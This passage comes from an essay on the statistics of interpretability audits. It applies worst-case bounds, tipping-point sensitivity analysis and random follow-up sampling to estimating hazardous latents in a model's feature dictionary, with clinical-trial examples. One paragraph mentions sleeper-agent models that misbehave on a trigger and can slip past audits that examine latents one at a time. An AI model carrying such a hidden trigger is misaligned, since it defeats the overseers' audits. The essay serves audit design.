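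Comparing two audits is harder still, because the widths of their intervals add. Suppose the team fine-tunes the model and repeats the audit on a new random draw, again with 40,000 failures, and finds 3 hazardous latents instead of 12. The second interval is 0.003% to 40.003%, so the change in the hazard rate could be anything from a fall of 40.009 percentage points to a rise of 39.991. Without an assumption about the unexamined latents, the team can't conclude that fine-tuning made the model safer.

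The bounds can establish that there are no hazardous latents, or none besides those found, only if auditors examine every latent. If auditors examined 999,999 of 1,000,000 latents and found no hazards, the hazard rate would be at most 0.0001%, but the last latent could still be hazardous. Even a complete examination would establish the absence of hazards only for the dictionary.

### Assumptions that narrow the interval

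Between assuming nothing and assuming MAR there are many intermediate positions. The table shows some of them for the invented audit.

| Assumption | Hazardous share of the dictionary |
|---|---|
| None; latents chosen arbitrarily | 0.0012% to 94.0012% |
| None; latents drawn at random | 0.012% to 40.012% |
| Random draw, and failures are at least as hazardous as successes | 0.02% to 40.012% |
| Random draw, and failures are at most as hazardous as successes | 0.012% to 0.02% |
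| Random draw, and failures are exactly as hazardous (MAR) | 0.02% |

The third and fourth rows are monotonicity assumptions, which fix the direction of a difference but not its size. The fourth narrows the interval from 40 points to less than a hundredth of a point, but it is hard to defend, because the reasons to suspect any difference suggest that hazardous latents are harder to explain. The third is easier to believe, but it leaves the upper end of the interval unchanged.

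A monotonicity assumption can also concern a recorded property, which economists call a monotone instrumental variable, the subject of *More on Monotone Instrumental Variables*. Suppose the auditors concentrate on the 10,000 latents with the highest attribution scores, explain 9,500 of them and find 8 hazardous. They explain 50,500 of the other 990,000 and find 4. The hazard rate in the high-scoring group is then between 0.08% and 5.08%. If low-scoring latents are no more likely to be hazardous than high-scoring ones, their rate can't exceed 5.08% either, and the upper limit on the rate across the whole dictionary falls from 94% to 5.08%. However, attribution can miss mechanisms that have backups, so hazards may be more common among low-scoring latents than this assumption allows.

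An ordinary instrument is a recorded variable that affects which outcomes a researcher sees but is unrelated to the outcomes themselves. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) gives an example with three clinicians. Taken separately, their records put the survival rate at 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6, and 0.5 to 1. If all three groups of patients have the same true rate, it must lie in all three intervals, so it is between 0.5 and 0.6, and neither of those bounds comes from the narrowest interval.

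Patients may choose their clinicians, so the assumption of equal survival may not hold. Auditors can avoid this problem by assigning effort at random. If some latents get one attempt at an explanation and others get ten, the two groups have the same hazard rate apart from chance, so an interval from either group applies to both. Auditors can also assign latents at random to different explainers. Suppose a general-purpose explainer is given 50,000 random latents, explains 42,500 and finds 6 hazardous, which puts the hazard rate between 0.012% and 15.012%. A second explainer, specialised in jailbreaks and other unusual inputs, is given another 50,000, explains only 20,000 and finds 25 hazardous, which puts the rate between 0.05% and 60.05%. Before allowing for sampling error, the rate must therefore lie between 0.05% and 15.012%, where the lower limit comes from the second explainer even though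 it failed on most of its latents.

Putting more effort into a random subsample of the failures, which a later section covers, also narrows the interval. A rough substitute for the missing outcome could help too. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) adds AI-generated measurements to worst-case bounds for this purpose. An auditor might ask a model to guess from raw activations whether an unexplained latent is hazardous. Those guesses would help only under some assumption about their errors, which may well be worst on the latents that the explainer failed to describe.

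Manski's *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003) covers several ways to narrow such intervals, including instruments and monotone assumptions. Manski holds that conclusions become less believable the more a researcher assumes, which he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. He considers the missing-at-random (MAR) assumption rarely credible outside ideal randomised experiments. The law doesn't rank particular assumptions, so auditors still have to argue for each one they use.

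### Bounding effects instead of counts

A worst-case count treats every unexamined latent as a possible hazard, even one that could hardly change the model's output. Auditors could instead ask how far the whole unexplained part could move the output at its worst value. Suppose a model refuses a request whenever some internal score is above zero. The explained part contributes 5 to the score, and the weights limit the unexplained part to between −3 and 3. The score is then at least 2, so the unexplained part cannot reverse the refusal, however many features it contains. Such a proof would support a claim that the hazard is absent for the inputs it covers, which no incomplete count can do.

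The difficult step is finding the limits of −3 and 3. The average of yes-or-no hazard judgements always lies between 0 and 1, but an effect has no built-in maximum. Manski showed that without one, missing data leave an average unbounded, so auditors have to derive the maximum from the model's weights.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* on a very small transformer that reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. They trained 151 copies from different random starting points, which averaged 99.92% accuracy. There are only 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so they could check any proof against the true accuracy.

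They first worked out how the model does the task. Its single attention head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers and a direct path from the last number to the output have little effect.

The proof built from this explanation has two parts. One is a program that calculates a minimum accuracy from the model's weights. The other is a mathematical argument that the program's answer never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights. The length of the proof is roughly the amount of arithmetic the program does.

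Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the program uses the value that would lower accuracy most, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. Ordinary ablation sets the unexplained part to zero or to its average, which shows how the model performs without that part but not how much the part could lower accuracy. Pessimal ablation corresponds to setting the hazard rate among unexamined latents to 1.

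Understanding the model makes the proof shorter because it reduces the number of cases to check. The head's output is a weighted average over the numbers it reads. So if the model gives the right answer when all the distracting numbers in a sequence are replaced with copies of any one of them, it also gives the right answer when they are mixed. The program therefore only has to check sequences with at most three distinct numbers, of which there are on the order of 64³, or 262,000. Still shorter proofs group similar numbers together, or replace parts of the model with simpler approximations, and assume the worst case for the differences.

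| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with up to three distinct numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group numbers and bound components separately | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for shared inputs | 2 million | 34.9% |

The correction in the last two rows addresses a common cause of loose worst-case bounds. Suppose one component contributes k and another contributes −k, where k depends on the input and is either 0 or 10. Their sum is always zero. But if the program finds the worst value of each component separately, it takes 0 from the first and −10 from the second, which would require k to be 0 and 10 at once. Gross and colleagues moved the shared part into a single term before looking for the worst case, so that most of it cancelled. This doubled the guaranteed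 accuracy without changing the model.

The quality of the explanation also mattered to how tight the guarantee was. Some proofs approximated the attention scores with a single simple pattern. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee tended to be tighter for models whose scores were closer to that pattern.

An auditor looking for a rare disaster needs a guarantee about the worst case more than one about average accuracy. Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety, raised this with Gross in an interview (Filan, 2025, *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*). Gross replied that the proofs already find the worst result within each group of inputs before averaging over the groups. The same strategy can therefore address a claim that no bad input exists, though the bounds might be much worse.

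### Why small errors become large bounds

The attention scores in this model come from multiplying four matrices. Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from each matrix and asked how much the leftovers, which look like random noise, could change the difference between two scores. In the model they studied most closely, the true maximum was under 1.85. Cheaper calculations gave much larger limits:

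| Method | Limit on the difference |
|---|---|
| Multiply the leftovers out and look | 1.85 |
| Multiply them out, then use the most the product can stretch a vector | 10.7 |
| Multiply together the most each matrix can stretch a vector | 43 |
| Multiply together the overall size of each matrix (its Frobenius norm) | 2,732 |

The last two methods never combine the matrices, so they must allow for each matrix sending its output in exactly the direction that the next one magnifies most. In the real model the noise points in unrelated directions and mostly doesn't build up, but a proof can't use that fact without establishing it, which may take as much computation as the full calculation. A more careful method brought the limit below 8, while a version of it that needs less computation gave 97. Using that version instead lowered the guaranteed accuracy from 64% to 29%.

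The problem should get worse with depth. If each layer can at most double an error, the worst-case error after 30 layers is about a billion times the original, even if the actual error never grows. Checking every input isn't a practical alternative for a large model. Gross told Filan that brute force on 20 numbers instead of four would take roughly as much computing as training GPT-4.

### What later work has done with larger models

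*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) sets out a way to build these proofs automatically, and Gross is one of its two corresponding authors. A crosscoder is a relative of the SAE that uses a single set of latents to reconstruct the activations at many layers. The proof follows the reconstruction error from layer to layer:

error limit at this layer = K × (error limit at the previous layer) + new error,

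where K is the most the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. Part of the new error comes from interactions, because a neuron's response to two latents together need not equal the sum of its responses to each alone.

The main experiments used a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. The bounds were informative within a single MLP layer, but for the whole model they were no better than what one would know without the proof. In a standard crosscoder, the strongest latent supplied on average only 30% of a neuron's total latent input. Training the crosscoder to reduce interactions raised this to 80%, but also raised reconstruction loss by 20%. So part of the looseness in the bounds comes from the crosscoder, and training can remove it. The paper also reports early evidence of significant interactions in sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave on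 a trigger. If that evidence holds up, examining latents one at a time could miss part of what makes such a model dangerous.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, reached larger models by settling for a weaker guarantee. They ran a model with its activations at one layer replaced by an SAE's reconstruction, and used only latents from a pool collected in advance. They then bounded the original model's average loss:

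loss ≤ loss of the restricted SAE version + average change in loss from reconstruction + Δ × η + allowance for sampling.

Here Δ is the full range the loss can take, and η is the share of inputs that need a latent outside the pool. The product Δ × η is the same as Manski's width, the range of the outcome times the missing share. If the loss can vary by 20 bits per token and 5% of inputs need a latent outside the pool, this product adds 1 bit per token.

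The bounds were non-vacuous for GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, which means only that the guaranteed loss was lower than the loss from assigning every token equal probability, about 17 bits per token for a vocabulary of 128,000. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal note that measuring the model's loss directly would give a tighter bound, and that their bound tests whether the SAE preserves the model's predictions. The bound limits only average loss, so a model could easily satisfy it and still respond dangerously to a rare trigger.

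In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) looked for circuits in image-recognition networks that stay close to the full network's output whatever values the remaining components take, as long as some input in a chosen region could produce those values. This is still a worst-case guarantee, but the restriction rules out many of the impossible combinations that loosen other bounds. To check a circuit, they joined a copy of it to the full network, gave each its own input, and filled the gaps in the circuit with activations from the full network. A verification program then searched for a violation. Circuits found by ordinary sampling could fail under even tiny changes. The guarantee is much stronger than a test on samples, but it covers only the chosen inputs and regions, and they did not test any language models.

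Another option, which Gross and colleagues suggested, is to replace the worst case with a typical case. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), from a project funded through the Alignment Research Center, takes a step in this direction. It describes a way to estimate a network's average output from its structure, more efficiently than by running it on sample inputs. The networks were wide and untrained, with random weights. In a trained model, whatever an auditor fails to understand may not behave like random noise, especially if it is a mechanism that training put there, so the auditor would also have to defend assuming the typical case.

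### Are the bounds too wide to use?

An old and obvious objection to worst-case bounds is that they can be too wide to guide a decision. The statistician William Cochran helped develop them in the 1950s for surveys with missing answers. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) recounts that he abandoned them because the results were often very conservative. He later wrote that the figures were too large to be useful. A company that learns that between 0.012% and 40.012% of latents are hazardous may reasonably feel it has learned nothing about whether to release its model.

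Manski answers that the interval's width is itself a finding. An auditor who reports 0.02% and one who reports the interval have the same data, so their reports differ only because the first adds an assumption. A company and a regulator may disagree about whether unexplained latents are more dangerous than explained ones, but both can accept the interval and then argue about that assumption directly. Manski also criticises researchers who preserve precision by switching to an easier question. An auditor does this by reporting the hazard rate "among interpretable latents" when the decision concerns the whole model.

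He also argues that people can make decisions using an interval without first picking one value inside it. One rule, maximin, is to choose the action whose worst possible outcome is best. Another, minimax regret, is to work out the most by which each action could fall short of the best alternative, and choose the action for which that shortfall is smallest.

Suppose that holding a model back is worth 40 on some scale, while releasing it could be worth anything from 0 to 100 depending on what the unexplained part does. Holding back is better under maximin, because the worst outcome of release is 0. Release is better under minimax regret, because holding back could forgo 60 while releasing could lose only 40. If the worst outcome of release is −1,000, releasing could lose 1,040, and holding back is better under both rules. A decision is therefore possible despite the wide interval, but it depends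 heavily on how bad the worst case is. A bound on effects could limit the worst case directly, while a bound on the hazardous share does little to limit it, because one hazardous latent might be enough to cause it.

Minimax regret can also favour a mixture. With the first set of numbers, 60% of users would receive the new model under Manski's formula and the rest would not, which limits the loss from either mistake. The formula assumes that what one person receives doesn't affect anyone else. That may be reasonable for a medical treatment, but not for a model that could attack computer systems everyone depends on.

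## How different would the unexamined features have to be to overturn the conclusion?

In a sensitivity analysis, the auditors state how the unexamined latents might differ from the examined ones, recompute the result for a range of differences, and report which differences would change their conclusion. This requires weaker assumptions than treating the two groups as alike, but stronger ones than assuming nothing about the unexamined latents.

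Many of these methods come from clinical trials, where patients often drop out before anyone can measure their outcomes. The National Research Council's *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2010) recommended that sensitivity analysis be a mandatory part of reporting a trial.

### Two ways to describe the difference

As before, Y is 1 for a hazardous latent and R is 1 for an examined one. Statisticians have two standard ways to model Y and R together when data are missing not at random (MNAR). *Comparison of Different LGM-Based Methods with MAR and MNAR Dropout Data* notes that Little and Rubin recommended both.

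A pattern-mixture model splits the latents by whether anyone examined them:

P(Y, R) = P(R) × P(Y | R).

The auditors can count the examined latents and know their hazard rate. For the unexamined ones, they shift that rate by a stated amount, δ, which is why the method is also called δ-adjustment. If the outcome is a measurement, δ is usually a difference. For example, a trial team might assume that dropouts' blood sugar is 5 points worse than that of similar patients who stayed. For a yes-or-no outcome, the National Research Council suggests a difference in log-odds, which keeps the shifted rate between 0 and 1. *Sensitivity Analysis for Not-at-Random Missing Data in Trial-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* also describes a multiplier, which is the easiest version to read when hazards are rare:

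rate among unexamined = δ × rate among examined.

A selection model starts from the outcome instead:

P(Y, R) = P(Y) × P(R | Y).

Here the auditors state how strongly a latent's chance of being examined depends on its hazard. In the panel's version, each unit of Y adds a stated amount α to the log-odds that a latent goes unexamined, so a hazardous latent's odds of going unexamined are e^α times a harmless one's.

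In the invented audit, suppose the auditors chose which latents to try in some arbitrary way. They left 940,000 latents unexamined and examined 60,000, or about 15.67 unexamined for each examined. The 12 hazardous latents they found then imply that they missed

12 × 15.67 × e^α = 188 × e^α.

The pattern-mixture model gives 940,000 × 0.0002 × δ = 188 × δ. Because hazardous latents are so rare, e^α and δ are almost exactly equal, so the auditors can ask either how much more often unexamined latents are hazardous or how much less likely hazardous latents are to be examined, whichever they find easier to think about. With more complicated data, the two approaches can give different estimates.

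### Why not estimate the difference from the data?

In 1979 the economist James Heckman proposed a selection model that estimates the difference instead of leaving the researcher to state it. It has two equations, which *Bayesian Robust Inference of Sample Selection Using Selection-t Models* (2014) reviews:

outcome = xβ + ε

examined if wγ + η > 0.

In an audit, the outcome could be how much a harmful behaviour falls when the auditor switches a latent off. The recorded properties are x and w, β and γ are weights to estimate, and ε and η stand for everything unrecorded. Heckman assumed that ε and η jointly follow a bell curve (a bivariate normal distribution) with correlation ρ. The average outcome among examined units is then

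xβ + ρσ × φ(wγ) ÷ Φ(wγ),

where σ is the standard deviation of ε, φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area to its left. The ratio φ/Φ is largest for units that had little chance of being examined. If those units have larger effects than their records predict, the model infers that ρ is positive and predicts smaller effects for the units nobody examined.

Without further information, that prediction depends on assuming a bell curve. If we could see only the people in a town who are taller than 170 cm, and heights followed a bell curve, we could estimate the number of shorter people from the shape of the visible part. But if the town had a large primary school, the visible part could look the same and the estimate would be far too low. Similarly, the auditor can check the shape only of what they measured. A bell curve also fits latents poorly, since 59,988 of the 60,000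 examined latents in the invented audit contribute nothing to the behaviour.

An instrument, such as a randomly assigned number of attempts at an explanation, can make the model less dependent on this assumption. *Point-Identifying Semiparametric Sample Selection Models with No Excluded Variable* (2025) notes that Heckman's estimators can perform poorly without one. Even with an instrument, the auditor would have to extrapolate to latents that no number of attempts would explain.

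Statisticians also disagree about which assumption causes the trouble. Some replace the bell curve with a heavier-tailed distribution. Bastos and Barreto-Souza (2020), in *A Generalized Heckman Model With Varying Sample Selection Bias and Dispersion Parameters*, looked at medical spending data that researchers often use to show that the model fails. They argue that the bell curve suits these data and that the problem may be assuming the same ρ for everybody.

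### The tipping point for the invented audit

Auditors who can't estimate δ can still work out how large it would have to be to matter. With the 12 hazardous latents they found, the dictionary's total is

total = 12 + 188δ.

Suppose the company had decided before the audit to tolerate up to 1,000 hazardous latents. The total reaches 1,000 when δ is 988 ÷ 188, or about 5.3. Econometricians call this tipping point a breakdown point, an idea that *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017) traces to a 1995 paper by Horowitz and Manski.

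| δ | Hazardous latents in the dictionary | Share of them examined |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 106 | 11.3% |
| 1 | 200 | 6.0% |
| 3 | 576 | 2.1% |
| 5.3 | about 1,000 | 1.2% |
| 10 | 1,892 | 0.6% |

The last column expresses the same numbers in terms of the selection model. The auditors examined 6% of all latents, so the conclusion fails if hazardous latents were about a fifth as likely as the average latent to be examined.

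A single δ treats the 900,000 latents that nobody tried and the 40,000 that the explainer failed on as one group. Giving each group its own δ changes the formula to

total = 12 + 180 × δ(never tried) + 8 × δ(failed).

If the untried latents are like the examined ones, the failures would have to be 101 times as hazardous to reach the tolerance. If the failures are like the examined ones, the untried latents would have to be only 5.4 times as hazardous (δ = 5.4). The conclusion is therefore most vulnerable to the arbitrary choice of which latents to try.

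A random draw would remove that danger. If the auditors had drawn their 100,000 latents at random, the total would be 10 × (12 + 8δ) = 120 + 80δ, where δ now applies only to latents the explainer failed on. The tipping point would rise to 11, which means the explainer would have to succeed on 60% of harmless latents but only 12% of hazardous ones. If we allow for sampling error by using the upper end of the 95% interval for the 12 findings, the tipping point falls to about 5.6, or a success rate of 21% on hazardous latents. Trial statisticians also have to choose whether to define tipping by the estimate or by the edge of its confidence interval.

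The multiplier δ would not work if the auditors had found no hazardous latents, because δ times zero is zero for every δ and the audit would look perfectly robust. They would have to state an added rate instead, which for 1,000 hazardous latents among the 940,000 unexamined ones is 0.106%. For the claim that there are no hazardous latents besides the 12 they did find, the tipping point is only δ = 1 ÷ 188, or about 0.005.

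### Judging a tipping point against recorded factors

Whether 5.3 is large depends on how strong this kind of selection tends to be. The statistician Paul Rosenbaum developed a way to ask a similar question about studies without random assignment. Researchers compare people with the same recorded properties and suppose that an unrecorded factor multiplies one person's odds of getting the treatment by up to some number. They then raise that number until the conclusion fails. *A calibrated sensitivity analysis for matched observational studies* (2018) observes that readers may still not know how to interpret the result, so it compares the unrecorded factor with measured factors in a study of second-hand smoke and lead in children's blood.

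A common form of benchmarking is to leave out one recorded factor and use the resulting change in the answer as a reference value. *Assessing Sensitivity to Unconfoundedness* (2020) classes a conclusion as robust if its breakdown point is larger than this value and sensitive if it is smaller. *Sensitivity Analysis in the Generalization of Experimental Results* (2022) uses benchmarks to judge whether a result from a sample holds for a population, which is close to an auditor's problem.

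In the invented audit, weighting the latents by how often they are active raised the estimated total from 200 to 580. A δ of about 3 would have the same effect, since 12 + 188 × 3.02 ≈ 580. The conclusion seems robust because overturning it would take a δ of 5.3, which is well above 3.

But this comparison is too generous. The auditors recorded frequency, so they should correct for it before asking what an unrecorded factor could add. After the correction they expect 568 hazardous latents among the unexamined, and the formula becomes

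total = 12 + 568δ,

where δ now compares unexamined latents with examined ones of similar frequency. The tipping point falls to 988 ÷ 568, or about 1.7. A second factor as strong as frequency would raise the total to about 1,700, so the conclusion that looked robust is in fact sensitive.

*Calibrated sensitivity models* (2024) builds the benchmark into the analysis by assuming that unmeasured factors are at most a stated multiple of the measured ones. Here that multiple would have to be about a half on a logarithmic scale, because 1.74 squared is about 3. A company that relies on this audit is therefore assuming that no unrecorded factor matters more than half as much as frequency on that scale.

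A benchmark can only guide that judgment. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) stresses that benchmarks do not limit how much an unrecorded factor could matter unless the researcher also assumes that it resembles the recorded ones. Auditors record what is easy to record, such as a latent's layer and activity, but a latent may be hard to explain for a quite different reason, such as a meaning that changes with context.

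Evidence from development economics suggests that recorded factors can understate how much missing cases differ from observed ones. *Missing data, breakdown point* (Ober-Reynolds, 2026) notes that in trials in developing countries, reweighting changes the estimates little, but adding people found through costly extra tracking can change them notably. An auditor who benchmarked δ only against the weights in such a trial would have chosen too small a value.

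### Asking experts

Experts may have a view about δ that no recorded factor captures. For a psychiatric trial, *How much can we learn about missing data?* used experts' opinions about the difference between the average scores of patients with and without final measurements. Most of their answers fell within 10 points either way, which the researchers used to limit the range they tested. The practice is controversial, according to *Information‐anchored sensitivity analysis*, and becomes difficult when experts must judge many quantities at once.

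Before the audit, auditors could separately ask several interpretability researchers, "If this explainer succeeds on 60 of 100 harmless latents, on how many of 100 hazardous ones would it succeed?" Suppose three researchers answer 40, 30 and 10. If the auditors drew the latents at random and found the same 12 hazardous ones, these answers imply totals of 300, 400 and 1,200 hazardous latents.

The average of the three totals is 633, which is within the tolerance of 1,000, even though one expert's answer implies that the model fails. The National Research Council panel lists averaging as one of three ways to reach a decision, suitable when reliable prior information exists. The others are to report the lowest and highest results over a plausible range, or to ask whether any plausible value reverses the conclusion. In an audit, where nobody has much experience with the quantity being estimated,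 averaging could hide a disagreement about whether the model passes. The auditors would do better to report all three totals and ask the third expert for reasons.

### Fixing the range before the result

Trial teams try to settle these judgements before they know the result. The FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), which the US drug regulator adopted from an international council, calls for a sensitivity analysis in the trial protocol and analysis plan. It names tipping point analysis as an option and suggests that company and regulator agree on the approach. It also recommends a structured approach over changing several assumptions at once, because simultaneous changes make it hard to see which assumption matters. The National Research Council panel wants companies to state their assumptions in terms that clinicians can understand, since a statistician alone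 can't judge whether dropouts are likely to be sicker.

The lung cancer trial CodeBreaK 200, which compared the drug sotorasib with standard chemotherapy, shows what can happen when the parties disagree about assumptions after the result is known. At any given time, sotorasib patients had about a third lower risk of their cancer progressing or of dying (hazard ratio 0.66). But 13% of the chemotherapy group never received their assigned drug, compared with 1.2% of the sotorasib group, and many of those untreated chemotherapy patients soon withdrew from the trial.

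The FDA's *ODAC Briefing Document*, prepared for an advisory committee meeting in October 2023, examined how different a trial's missing patients would have to be to change its result. It considered 20 patients with no scans after the start of the trial and 19 who had switched to sotorasib. The result would lose statistical significance if their risk was at least 50% lower than that of the patients still in follow-up. The manufacturer, Amgen, presented other tipping point analyses and called the FDA's assumptions too optimistic about the chemotherapy group. The committee voted 10 to 2 that the trial's main outcome could not be reliably interpreted (FDA, *Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting*, 2023).

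Even outsiders found the tipping point hard to judge. In *Tipping Point Sensitivity Analysis for Missing Data in Time-to-Event Endpoints*, Oodally, Wang and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the data from published graphs. Considering only the early dropouts from the chemotherapy group, they found that the result tipped if the dropouts' risk was 55% lower than that of patients who stayed, or 0.68 (0.45 ÷ 0.66) times that of patients on sotorasib. They thought this unlikely because the dropouts had few other treatments available, but they also judged that the resulting survival curve was not overly optimistic and might support the FDA's doubts.

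Translating a tipping point into familiar terms can also go wrong. In Oodally and colleagues' second example, a breast cancer trial of the drug neratinib, the result tipped if early dropouts from the neratinib group had 2.2 times the risk the model predicted for them. Oodally and colleagues divided 2.2 by the trial's hazard ratio of 0.72 and concluded that these patients would need about three times the placebo group's risk, which they called highly improbable. They should have multiplied, because neratinib patients had 0.72 times the placebo group's risk. The dropouts would then need about 1.6 times the placebo group's risk, which is much more plausible.

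Oodally and colleagues recommend fixing the rules for choosing the range in advance, because the results might otherwise influence how people interpret the analysis. In the invented audit, a company that already knows the tipping point is 5.3 could call any δ above 4 implausible, while a critic could insist on testing values up to 8. The data would not rule out either range. The company could also raise its tolerance from 1,000 to 2,000, which would move the tipping point to 10.6. An audit plan should therefore specify the tolerance, the form of δ, the recorded factors to correct for, the plausible range, and what the company will do if the tipping point falls within that range.

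Good practice is still rare even in medicine. Tan, Cro and colleagues (2021), in *A review of the use of controlled multiple imputation*, searched six years of trials in two leading medical journals. Only 16 trials used controlled multiple imputation, 9 of them with a δ, and only 5 of the 16 fully reported their methods. The sensitivity analysis agreed with the main result in 12 of 14 trials. But a team that tests only small values of δ will nearly always find agreement.

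### If nobody knows a credible range

Clinicians have watched many patients after they left a trial, yet still disagreed about CodeBreaK 200. Nobody has comparable experience with latents that an explainer failed to describe. A critic could fairly say that any range of δ for model internals is a guess, and that a precise-looking tipping point makes the guess seem scientific.

Auditors can calculate a tipping point without choosing a range. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* suggests this approach may appeal to researchers who struggle to specify values. *Robustness intervals for competing risks analysis with causes of failure* (2025) reports the whole range of differences over which a finding stays significant. In its study of HIV patients, some findings held for every odds ratio tested, from about 0.01 to 148, while others held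 only over a narrower range. Most people could accept an audit's conclusion without agreeing on a plausible δ if the tipping point were 148, but few would accept it if the tipping point were 1.1.

Leaving δ out doesn't avoid the guess either, since that amounts to setting it to 1.

The objection is strongest for intermediate tipping points, such as the invented audit's 1.7. In such cases, the auditors need evidence about δ. They could plant hidden behaviours in test copies of the model and count how often the explainer succeeds on the latents responsible. If it succeeded on 20 of 40, the 95% interval for its success rate would run from about 34% to 66%, well above the random-draw audit's tipping points of 12% or 21%. However, planted behaviours may be easier to explain than ones that arise in ordinary training. Auditors could also return to some of the unexplained latents and try harder to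 explain them.

Without such evidence, an auditor may have to report that the question is undecided. Similarly, under the FDA guideline on trials, the regulator might not accept an analysis as a basis for a decision if the company can't thoroughly investigate how departures from its assumptions would affect the result. Even a very high tipping point would not account for features that have no latent.

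## What is gained by returning to a random sample of the features that resisted explanation?

Auditors can take a random sample of the latents they failed to explain and work much harder on those, which replaces part of their guess about the unexplained latents with evidence. Statisticians call this double sampling. Jerzy Neyman described the design in 1938, and Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz applied it to nonresponse in 1946. In their version, a survey organisation posts a cheap questionnaire to its whole sample, then sends interviewers to a random selection of the people who did not reply. Smith (2006) describes a more recent use in *The Subsampling of Nonrespondents on the 2004 General Social Survey*, and notes that the follow-up is intensive and sometimes tailored to the nonrespondents.

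Auditors also have to choose at random which of the unexplained features to return to. If they chose the ones that looked most promising, the new results would represent only promising failures. *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs* raises a similar concern about business surveys, where small firms in effect opt in to responding, so it is debatable whether the respondents are still a probability sample without a random follow-up. In an audit with a random follow-up, the hazard rate in the follow-up estimates the rate among all the features that resisted explanation, however much they differ from the explained ones, so the auditors don't need to assume that the data are missing at random (MAR).

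### Bounds for those who fail twice

Hansen and Hurwitz assumed that everyone in the follow-up would answer. In practice some people never do, and Rao (1986), in *Ratio estimation with subsampling the nonrespondents*, proposed estimators for surveys with such a "Hard-Core". Coppock, Gerber and colleagues (2017), in *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes*, took a more cautious approach. They apply worst-case bounds, but only to the people who fail to respond both times. For a single group and a yes-or-no outcome, their bounds are

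lowest rate = r₁h₁ + (1 − r₁)r₂h₂

highest rate = lowest rate + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂).

Auditors first explain a share r₁ of the latents, and the hazard rate among those is h₁. They then follow up a random sample of the rest and explain a share r₂ of it, with hazard rate h₂ among those explained. The overall hazard rate is lowest if every latent still unexplained is harmless, and highest if all of them are hazardous. The gap between these bounds is the product of the two failure rates, (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂). Following up more latents makes the estimate more precise but does not change the size of this gap.

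Coppock and colleagues tried the method on an online experiment in which 1,980 people read an article describing American voters either as sharply divided or as looking for common ground. Ten days later, a second survey asked how polarised they thought voters were, and 536 of them did not complete it. Worst-case bounds put the article's effect between −1.54 and 1.71 on a scale from 0 to 6. The researchers then picked 100 of the 536 at random and offered them $4 instead of $1, and 72 responded. Following up with fewer than a fifth of the missing people narrowed the interval by 72%, to between −0.34 and 0.57. It still included zero, so the researchers could not tell whether the article had any effect.

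### The follow-up in the invented audit

Suppose the auditors drew their 100,000 latents at random, explained 60,000 and found 12 hazardous. They now draw 400 of the 40,000 failures at random and study them much harder. They manage to explain 300, of which 1 is hazardous, and the other 100 remain unexplained. The bounds become

lowest rate = 0.6 × 0.0002 + 0.4 × 0.75 × 1/300 = 0.00112

highest rate = 0.00112 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10112.

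The hazardous share of the dictionary is therefore between about 0.11% and 10.1%, before sampling error. Without the follow-up, it was between 0.012% and 40.012%. The auditors narrowed the interval by three quarters by studying 1% of the failures. Trying another 100,000 latents by the original method would have left the interval 40 points wide.

The follow-up has greatly lowered the worst case, but it hasn't shown that the model exceeds the company's preset tolerance of 1,000 hazardous latents in the dictionary. The lower end of the interval has risen from 120 to 1,120, but 1,000 of those come from a single finding, because each latent in the follow-up represents 100 failures and each failure represents 10 latents in the dictionary. For one finding in 400, the 95% interval is 0.006% to 1.4%, so that finding could represent anything from about 25 to about 5,500 hazardous latents. If we allow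 for sampling error in both rounds, the hazardous share of the whole dictionary is between roughly 0.01% and 12%.

The follow-up also provides some evidence about δ, the ratio of the hazard rate among failures to the rate among successes. The rate among the 300 newly explained latents is 0.33%, about 17 times the original 0.02%. That ratio is above the tipping point of 11, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 92, even assuming that the 100 remaining failures resemble the 300. If failures were no more hazardous than successes, the auditors would find at least one hazard among 300 about 6% of the time. The finding is a good reason to enlarge the follow-up, but not to reject the model.

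Hansen and Hurwitz also worked out how to divide a budget between the two rounds. Under the variance formula that Coppock and colleagues use, more than 99% of the variance in the lower end comes from the 400 follow-ups. Suppose that following up one latent takes as much work as 100 first attempts, so that the whole audit takes as much work as 140,000 first attempts. If the rates above were correct, the auditors would have done better to try about 7,300 latents at first and follow up about 1,330 of the roughly 2,900 failures. This would take about the same amount of work and cut the standard error of the lower end from 0.10 to 0.056 percentage points. The auditors would need a pilot to estimate the rates before they could plan this.

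A cost ratio of 100 is plausible. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) compared ways to score a description of a latent. At the prices they used, these methods cost from less than a cent to about $2.20 per latent.

A random follow-up can make up for a first round that was not random. Suppose the auditors had chosen which latents to try arbitrarily, leaving 940,000 unexamined and an interval 94 points wide. If they then drew 400 of the 940,000 at random and explained 360 of them, the width would fall to 9.4 points, because the 400 would represent all the unexamined latents, regardless of why they had not been examined.

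### Keeping the verdicts comparable

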